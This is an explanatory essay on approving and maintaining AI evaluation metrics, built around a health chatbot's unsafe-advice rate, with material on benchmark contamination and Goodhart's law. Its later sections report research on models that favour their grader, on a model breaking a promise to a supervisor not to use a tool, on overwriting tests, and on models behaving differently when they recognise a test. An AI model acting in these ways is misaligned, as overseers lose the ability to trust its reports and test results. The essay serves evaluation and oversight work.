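- Evidence: the support for each inference, and who collected it.
- Known failures: faults the metric misses, and things that change the score without changing the property.
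- Threshold: the result that would lead to action, and the reason for choosing it.
- Approver: a named person, with any interest they have in the outcome.
- Expiry: the date after which the approval lapses unless someone renews it.

The record should document refused uses as carefully as approved ones. People copy scores into presentations, advertisements and contracts, often without the original caveats. If the record includes the entry "refused for publication", a colleague can't argue that nobody had considered publication, as they could if it listed only approved uses.

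Recording the reason for the threshold matters because people soon treat an unexplained number as a scientific fact. If the record states only that a gap of 3.7 points counts as a real difference, a later team may keep using that figure after doubling the number of scenarios, without realising that it was the margin of error for the old test.

### Evaluation Cards and current reporting

The closest existing tool to such a record is the reporting system for AI test results described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They then built software that gathers published results and shows readers what information is missing.

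Readers can trace each score on a card to its source. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics benchmarks, comes from the accuracy that one organisation reported for the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The card also shows whether readers have enough settings to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of it agree. A summary view gives policy staff the same information in plain language.

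Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, with these findings:

| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Basic settings needed to rerun the test | At least one missing for 96.5% of scores |
| Completeness of a benchmark's documentation | Median of 10.7% |
| Independent confirmation | Only one party had reported 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs |
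| Agreement where several organisations reported the same metric | Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups |

The missing settings are often basic. Temperature was missing for 93.9% of scores, and maximum reply length for 95.6%. For 180 pairs that both the model's developer and an outside evaluator reported, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

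The documentation figure probably understates how well developers document their benchmarks. A score of 10.7% is equivalent to three of the 28 fields being filled in. But many of those fields come from automatically generated descriptions of the benchmarks, and the software had matched descriptions for only 211 of the 635. The median benchmark therefore probably had no description, even if its developers had published a good paper. One of the fields left empty for every benchmark records whether it is still maintained, which developers have to volunteer to Evaluation Cards itself. The missing settings are stronger evidence of poor reporting, though some developers may have published them where the software did not look. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements could be due to chance.

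A card and an approval record both cover definitions, settings, intended uses and limitations. The card describes a reported result, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks. The card therefore has no entry for who accepted the metric, which uses they refused, or what result would trigger action. It could supply much of the evidence for an approval, but a person still has to make the decision even if the card is complete, because the completeness score measures whether information is present, not how rigorous the work was.

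### The chatbot's approval record

The health company asked to use its rate to compare versions of the chatbot and to publish a figure for the public. The approver accepts the comparison but refuses publication.

| Entry | Unsafe-advice rate |
|---|---|
| Construct | The chatbot's tendency to give advice that would harm a person who followed it. Covers overdoses, dangerous combinations of medicines, false reassurance, and failure to direct a person at risk of self-harm to urgent help. Excludes rudeness, breaches of privacy, and useless but harmless advice |
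| Approved use | Deciding which of two versions of this chatbot gives less unsafe advice, when the same grader labels both on the same scenarios |
| Refused uses | Publishing an absolute rate, setting a limit for the first release, and comparing the chatbot with a rival's |
| Version | Scenario set 1 (40 scenarios in 10 wordings each), and the grader's model version, instructions and settings. Refusals reported separately |
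| Evidence | Sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 on 200 conversations labelled by clinicians. Margin of 3.7 points on the difference between two versions |
| Known failures | Caveats can change the grader's error rates. Too few scenarios to detect a complete loss of the ability to account for drug interactions |
| Threshold | A difference of more than 3.7 points in the share flagged, because a smaller one could be chance. Clinicians must confirm the direction before a new version reaches patients |
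| Approver | The head of clinical safety, who built neither the chatbot nor the test and whose bonus does not depend on the release date |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or earlier if the grader or the scenarios change |

The comparison is easier to defend because some of the grader's errors cancel out. The grader's reading is 10 points plus 0.70 times the true rate, so when the company subtracts one version's reading from the other's, the 10 points disappear:

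difference in readings = 0.70 × difference in true rates

The grader therefore makes the gap between the versions look 30% smaller than it is, but doesn't reverse their order. The company can choose the safer version without knowing the true rate of either.

This holds only if the grader's error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose the reading falls from 16% to 12% after engineers retrain the chatbot. If the new version's style raised the grader's specificity from 0.90 to about 0.94, the reading would fall by that much without any change in the safety of the advice. Reliably detecting such a small shift in specificity would require labelling almost 600 safe conversations from each version.

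A targeted check takes less clinician time. A fall from 16% to 12% means the grader flagged 64 of the old version's 400 test conversations and 48 of the new one's. Suppose its labels changed for 60 of the 400, 38 from unsafe to safe and 22 from safe to unsafe. Clinicians can read both versions of those 60, without knowing which is which, plus both versions of 40 others chosen at random. That makes 200 conversations, the same number they labelled before. If the new version only sounds more careful, they will find many of the 38 apparent improvements are no safer than before. The random 40 help show whether the grader is missing changes elsewhere.

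Even with this check, the metric can confirm only large improvements. The reading has to fall by more than 3.7 points, which means the true rate has to fall by more than 5.3, for example from 8.6% to 3.3%. An update that cut the chatbot's unsafe advice by a third, or increased it by a third, would probably show no clear difference. The company must not treat "no clear difference" as proof that an update is as safe as the version it replaces. With 160 scenarios instead of 40, the metric could detect changes half as large.

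The metric could fail to show that the model has stopped accounting for drug interactions entirely, so clinicians should check for this directly before each release until the testers write more scenarios about drug interactions.

An absolute rate relies much more heavily on all four inferences. For scoring and generalisation, the corrected rate of 8.6% has a margin of about 12 points once the company allows for clustering, so the true figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 21%. Extrapolation is weaker still, because the figure gives crisis conversations a quarter of the weight and comes from testers who were pretending to be ill. Reweighting it to match the assumed pattern of real use would lower it to 3.5%. Most readers would take a published 8.6% as a patient's chance of getting harmful advice, but the company has little evidence for that interpretation.

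The approver can state what evidence would change the decision. Clinicians would have to label about 750 conversations, each from a different scenario, to estimate the rate for these kinds of scenario to within 2 percentage points. The company would also need records of real use to set the weights, and a trial in which volunteers use the chatbot.

Because the metric isn't approved for measuring the absolute rate, the company can't use it to decide on the first release. The company had planned to approve the chatbot if its rate was low enough, but a limit of 10% would fall in the middle of that wide range. The first release has to rest instead on the clinicians' own labels and a trial with volunteers. For later releases, the company can use the metric to compare each new version with the one patients already have.

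### Whether the work is worth its cost

If three clinicians each spend five minutes on every conversation, labelling 200 conversations takes 50 hours of their combined time. A small company may object to repeating that for every update. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms and checklists that they must fill in by hand, and an approval record is partly such a form.

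In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Science, February 2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues at the European Commission adapt the EU law principle of proportionality to decide how much testing is enough for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises the three steps. The first, suitability, is to check whether an evaluation provides enough information about a specific risk. The second, necessity, is to check whether a less burdensome evaluation would provide comparable information. The third, balancing, is to weigh the information against the burden.

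For the chatbot, the necessity step supports the approver's split decision. For an absolute rate, clinicians' labels on a random sample give a smaller margin of error than the same number of labels used to correct the grader, and using the grader also adds work. For weekly comparisons during development, the grader takes none of the clinicians' time, and an engineer misled by it can usually undo the change. The company can therefore save the 50-hour check for versions it intends to give to patients.

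Balancing information against working hours is harder, because they have no common unit. The balance also depends on how informative a test is, which nobody knows until someone has validated it. It is therefore practical to start with the quickest checks that could rule the metric out. In an afternoon, the company can grade a chatbot that sends only blank replies and plant a few overdoses. If the metric fails these checks, the company has saved the clinicians' time.

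Proportionality does not justify skipping validation. A test with no evidence of validity has not passed the suitability step, so the principle gives no reason to run it, however few resources it needs. Software can fill in the versions and settings in the paperwork, which leaves the approver with perhaps two pages that require judgement.

### Approval by the people who built the system

The company's head of clinical safety is an employee, and everyone involved knows that the business may fail if the chatbot does. The gap between developers and outsiders in the Evaluation Cards survey is some reason for concern, although leaving out a temperature setting is more likely to be careless than deceitful.

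All four approval systems let insiders do some of the work. Laboratories validate their own methods, tool developers collect the evidence for the FDA, and banks can have their own staff challenge their models. The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Builders should be involved because they often know about weaknesses that an outsider would take months to find.

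An approver's ability to refuse matters more than their technical skill. Someone who reports to the head of product and has never turned anything down provides little protection. The Federal Reserve advises that challengers should have enough standing to get things changed. The company could give the head of clinical safety the power to block a use of the metric and require any manager who overrules that decision to sign the record.

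This is probably not enough for a product that can injure people. An outside clinician and a statistician could repeat the main calculations from the raw labels in a few days, and the company could publish the record, as the FDA publishes its summaries. These reviewers can have conflicts of interest too, since the company chooses and pays them. Publication is the better safeguard because it lets people the company did not choose look for mistakes.

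### Inquiry instead of measurement

A more basic objection is that better documentation cannot fix a system of oversight built on scores. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that the tests come from the same competitive environment as the products. Developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, so scores rise but the systems do not necessarily become safer. The same thing happens when schools teach to the test and when programmers are paid by the line of code. Gasser and colleagues see less to slow this process in AI, because benchmarks can feed directly into the reward that a model learns to maximise. They want oversight to be based on learning and inquiry instead of scores.

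Gasser and colleagues are right that training the chatbot to satisfy its grader is a danger, because it would undermine the assumption of equal error rates on which every comparison depends. But they overstate this when they write that models adapt "while they are being evaluated". A finished model can recognise a test and behave differently, but its weights don't normally change during the test. It adapts lastingly only if developers use the scores or similar material in later training. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the grader and some of the scenarios away from the engineers who train the chatbot.

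Investigations can also fail. When Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden goal, the team that could only talk to the model did not find it. An investigator who finds one dangerous reply cannot tell from it whether such replies are common or whether a recent fix made them rarer. Answering those questions requires counting such replies, and that count needs to be validated like any other metric.

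The two approaches work better together because each can find faults the other misses. A clinician who talks freely with the chatbot might discover that it recommends normal adult doses to people with kidney disease, a fault that no test scenario covers. The testers can then write scenarios to measure how often it happens. The company could set aside 10 of the clinicians' 50 hours for unscripted conversations and write scenarios for every new kind of fault they find before the next comparison.

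## How an approved metric loses its validity

The head of clinical safety approved the unsafe-advice rate for twelve months of use, but it could stop being valid well before they end. The scenarios could leak, the engineers could train the chatbot to satisfy the grader, the chatbot could learn to recognise tests, or patients could start using it differently. Any of these changes could make the chatbot look safer than it is, even though the formula would stay the same. This is why NIST's Measure 1.2 calls for regular reassessment.

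### Leaked test items

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which can include published test items and their answers. A model may then pass a test partly from memory, a problem called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, had this problem and also had faulty tests. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a bug report and the code, and it passes if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and removing those with faults. OpenAI withdrew its support on 23 February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

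OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation, so they reject other correct fixes | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the problem description omits | 18.8% |
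| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had difficulty solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

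Some models had prior knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorized, so we know that contamination occurred but not how much it raised scores.

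OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Pass rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a second audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company retracted its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

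The health company keeps its scenarios private, but an engineer could still copy them into the training data. To detect this, the testers can write 40 fresh scenarios of the same kinds and run the old and new versions of the chatbot on both sets:

| | Original scenarios | Fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 16% | 16% |
| Retrained version | 8% | 15% |
| Improvement | 8 points | 1 point |

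The old version's scores show that the fresh scenarios are about as hard as the originals. The two improvements differ by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the retrained chatbot has probably learned the original scenarios. The company should retire those scenarios, remove them from the training data and keep a reserve set that the engineers never see.

### Scores too close to tell apart

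A test can also become saturated because systems have improved. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to treat a benchmark with *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. Under this rule, 500 items count as about 22. A benchmark of that size would be rated highly saturated if models scoring around 80% were six points apart, although an ordinary significance test would detect the difference. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, but the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better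 evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are. Keeping test items secret did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the benchmarks did this.

The unsafe-advice rate will saturate too. Because of the grader's false alarms, even a perfect chatbot would score about 10%, and the company counts only differences of more than 3.7 points. Once the score falls below 13.7%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 5.3%, the company cannot use the metric to confirm any further improvement. A run of updates with no clear difference in score would be a sign of saturation. The company can fix this by using a grader with fewer false alarms, adding scenarios or choosing harder ones.

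If a metric saturates and clinicians also find almost no unsafe advice, the chatbot may simply have become good at what the test covers.

### Optimising against the metric

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a metric and a goal are imperfectly correlated, so the option that scores highest on the metric is usually not the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. In causal Goodhart, the two are correlated without one causing the other, so raising the metric doesn't advance the goal. For example, informative answers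 may be both longer and better, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the metric.

For the chatbot, they might look like this:

| Variant | What could happen | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Engineers try many changes and keep the one with the luckiest score | The improvement shrinks on a second test | Retest the winner on fresh scenarios |
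| Extremal | Warnings grow so long that users miss the dose | Volunteers misread replies that the grader passes | Limit the change to the range that clinicians have checked |
| Causal | The chatbot adds "see a doctor" to every reply, including bad ones | The score improves but the advice stays the same | Grade the advice without the added phrase |
| Adversarial | An engineer or the model exploits a weakness in the grader | The grader and clinicians increasingly disagree | Keep the grader out of training, and use a second one |

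The regressional variant can occur without bad intentions. If engineers try one change that makes no difference to safety on average, there is a 2.5% chance that it will score more than 3.7 points higher than the current version. If they try 20 such changes and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will score that much higher.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse when optimising a metric backfires. They write the metric *M* as the goal *G* plus a discrepancy *ξ*:

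*M* = *G* + *ξ*

If *G* and *ξ* are independent and follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, then among cases that score above a very high threshold *m*, the average value of the goal is approximately:

*m* × variance of *G* ÷ (variance of *G* + variance of *ξ*)

If the variance of the goal is three times that of the discrepancy between metric and goal, about three quarters of an extreme score reflects the goal. The correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but choosing higher scores still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

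The result can be much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning very large errors are rare but not negligible. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an error than from real quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the metric and the goal can even be negatively correlated among the top scores. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal falls to its minimum as the metric rises.

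That example assumes that large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. But software exploits, such as overwriting the tests on SWE-Lancer, can produce errors of this kind. The company should therefore be more suspicious of a very large improvement than of a modest one.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that a grader scores highly. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary test scores can't distinguish them.

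Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model sided with its grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote in the style it associated with the grader, the model was siding with the grader. The documents described only preferences, so the models could not imitate an example of an AI obeying its grader.

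The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four stages of one capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. They trained 36 altered copies of each stage, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, preference for the grader increased in later stages, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

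The model was also tested for honesty. It had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the task.

| What the documents taught | Early stage broke the promise | Late stage broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
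| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late-stage model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the copy that became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that copy could easily conclude that the model valued honesty for its own sake.

Højmark and colleagues validated their measure with a known-answer test. They trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the measure identified the right authority in most cases. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The measure also rose sharply for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks when other researchers trained it. Its average shift towards the grader's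 preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study gives developers a reason to check whether their models become more focused on the grader, but it does not show that every model does.

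The health company's unsafe-advice rate is most at risk of losing its validity if engineers reward the chatbot for passing the same grader that produces the rate. In that case, clinicians should label conversations from the start and end of training. If the chatbot improves much more by the grader's labels than by the clinicians', the company should stop using the grader to compare those versions and train against a different one.

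### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but this may become harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-deployment tests which indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

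To see why recognition matters, suppose that the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 4% of conversations that it takes for tests and 12% of the others. It recognises 90% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests:

rate in testing = (0.90 × 4%) + (0.10 × 12%) = 4.8%

rate in use = (0.05 × 4%) + (0.95 × 12%) = 11.6%

Running more test conversations would only make the 4.8% estimate more precise. The 6.8-point gap is the difference in recognition (85 points) multiplied by the difference in behaviour (8 points), so it disappears if either difference is zero. A model that recognises every test but always behaves the same way would still give valid results. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how far recognition changes the behaviour of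 Claude Mythos 5.2.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For each of three leading developers, the newest model did best. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

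The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites a study that found limited effects when models mentioned a test in their reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

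The health company can check whether the chatbot recognises tests by asking it to sort test conversations from real ones. It can then run each scenario with and without a sentence that reveals the test. If the unsafe rate falls when the sentence is included, the chatbot's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. An unchanged rate would be weaker evidence that recognition has no effect, because the chatbot may have suspected a test both times.

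Testers can make scenarios less recognisable as tests by copying the length, spelling and missing details of patients' messages. This is less effective for some risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that high-stakes situations can look like tests simply because people probably don't yet use models in them. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

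### New users and new tasks

Sometimes the test and the chatbot stay the same but patients start using the chatbot differently. Suppose the company lets users send photographs of prescriptions, and 8% of conversations soon include one. None of the 400 test conversations does. If the chatbot gave unsafe advice in 30% of the conversations with photographs, the rate across all real use would rise from 3.5% to 5.6%, but the test score would stay the same.

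The company can detect this by sorting a sample of real conversations into the four scenario families each month and tracking the share that fits none. To fix it, the company can write scenarios for the new use and have clinicians check whether the definition of harmful advice still covers it. Until then, the approval should not extend to conversations with photographs.

### Linking an old version to a new one

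Replacing a grader or scenarios makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, and changing the scaffold can do the same. The research group Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a model's score may differ from an earlier one for that reason alone.

Suppose the supplier of the chatbot's grader plans to retire it. The replacement catches 90% of unsafe conversations instead of 80%, and passes 96% of safe ones instead of 90%. Before the old grader disappears, the company has both label the same conversations, including the sets with planted replies from its known-answer test:

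| Conversations | True unsafe rate | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies replaced with safe ones | 0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Current chatbot | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| One reply in eight replaced with a dangerous one | 20% | 24.0% | 21.2% |

The current chatbot's score drops by 4.6 points although its advice is identical. This exceeds the 3.7-point threshold, so anyone comparing last month's score with this month's would wrongly report an improvement.

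The three pairs of scores lie on a straight line, which links the scales. When the old score rises by 14 points, from 10.0% to 24.0%, the new one rises by 17.2, or 1.23 times as much:

new score = 4.0 + 1.23 × (old score − 10.0)

An old score of 13%, for example, corresponds to about 7.7% on the new scale. The company can use this conversion to continue its chart of past scores, but it has to recalculate the 3.7-point threshold because the new grader will have a different margin of error.

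Real scores would not fit a line this neatly, and estimating the link from a few conversations adds error. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem when they rescaled scores from different sources to a common mean and spread. They gave the rescaled values only a tenth of the weight because some groups were small. A formula also cannot link two graders that measure different things. If one counts refusals as unsafe and the other does not, the company should start a new series.

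Scores on old and new sets of scenarios can be compared through the scenarios they share. Suppose the company keeps 20 of its 40 scenarios and replaces the rest. An old version of the chatbot scored 16% on the old set, and a new version scores 18% on the new set, where lower is better. On the 20 shared scenarios, the old version scored 15% and the new one 12%. The new version may therefore be safer, and its overall score may be higher because the new set is harder. However, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so 20 shared scenarios are too few to be sure. The shared scenarios must also not have leaked, or a lower score could reflect memorised answers rather than safer advice.

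It is simpler to avoid linking. If the company can still run the old version, it should test both versions on the new scenarios with the new grader, which is the comparison the approval record allows.

### When to check again and when to withdraw

Some events should suspend the approval until someone has completed a check:

| Event | Check before using the metric again |
|---|---|
| The grader's model, instructions or settings change | Run it on the 200 conversations that clinicians labelled, and link the scales |
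| Scenarios leak or enter the training data | Compare improvements on original and fresh scenarios |
| Engineers train against the grader or a similar one | Have clinicians label conversations from before and after training |
| The chatbot moves to a new language model | Re-estimate the grader's error rates, and test for recognition |
| The company adds a feature, a language or a group of users | Map the new uses to scenarios and to the definition of harm |
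| Someone reports a serious harm that the test did not anticipate | Find out whether the scenarios, the grader or the definition missed it |
| Twelve months pass | Review the whole approval record |

Software can do much of the monitoring between these events, though clinicians still have to do the labelling. Every night it can run the grader on the 200 labelled conversations, which would reveal an unannounced update by the supplier. If 4 of the grader's labels usually change from one night to the next and 20 change tonight, somebody should investigate. Software can also test the grader on blank replies and replies with planted overdoses, search new training data for the wording of the scenarios, and raise an alert when successive versions get similar scores.

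The company should decide in advance when to stop using the metric. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers set rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. The company would have good reason to withdraw approval of the unsafe-advice rate if clinicians clearly rank two versions in the opposite order from the metric, if the metric can no longer detect differences the clinicians can see, or if the scenarios have leaked and nobody can replace them. If the company can repair the fault, it can suspend the metric instead, but the repaired version needs new evidence before anyone uses it.

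A replacement needs the same scrutiny, as OpenAI's experience with SWE-Bench Pro shows. If no replacement is ready, clinicians can compare versions directly, which takes longer but doesn't depend on the failed metric. The company should also work out when the fault began and reopen any release decisions that have relied on the metric since then, because patients may still be using a version that only appeared safer because of the fault.
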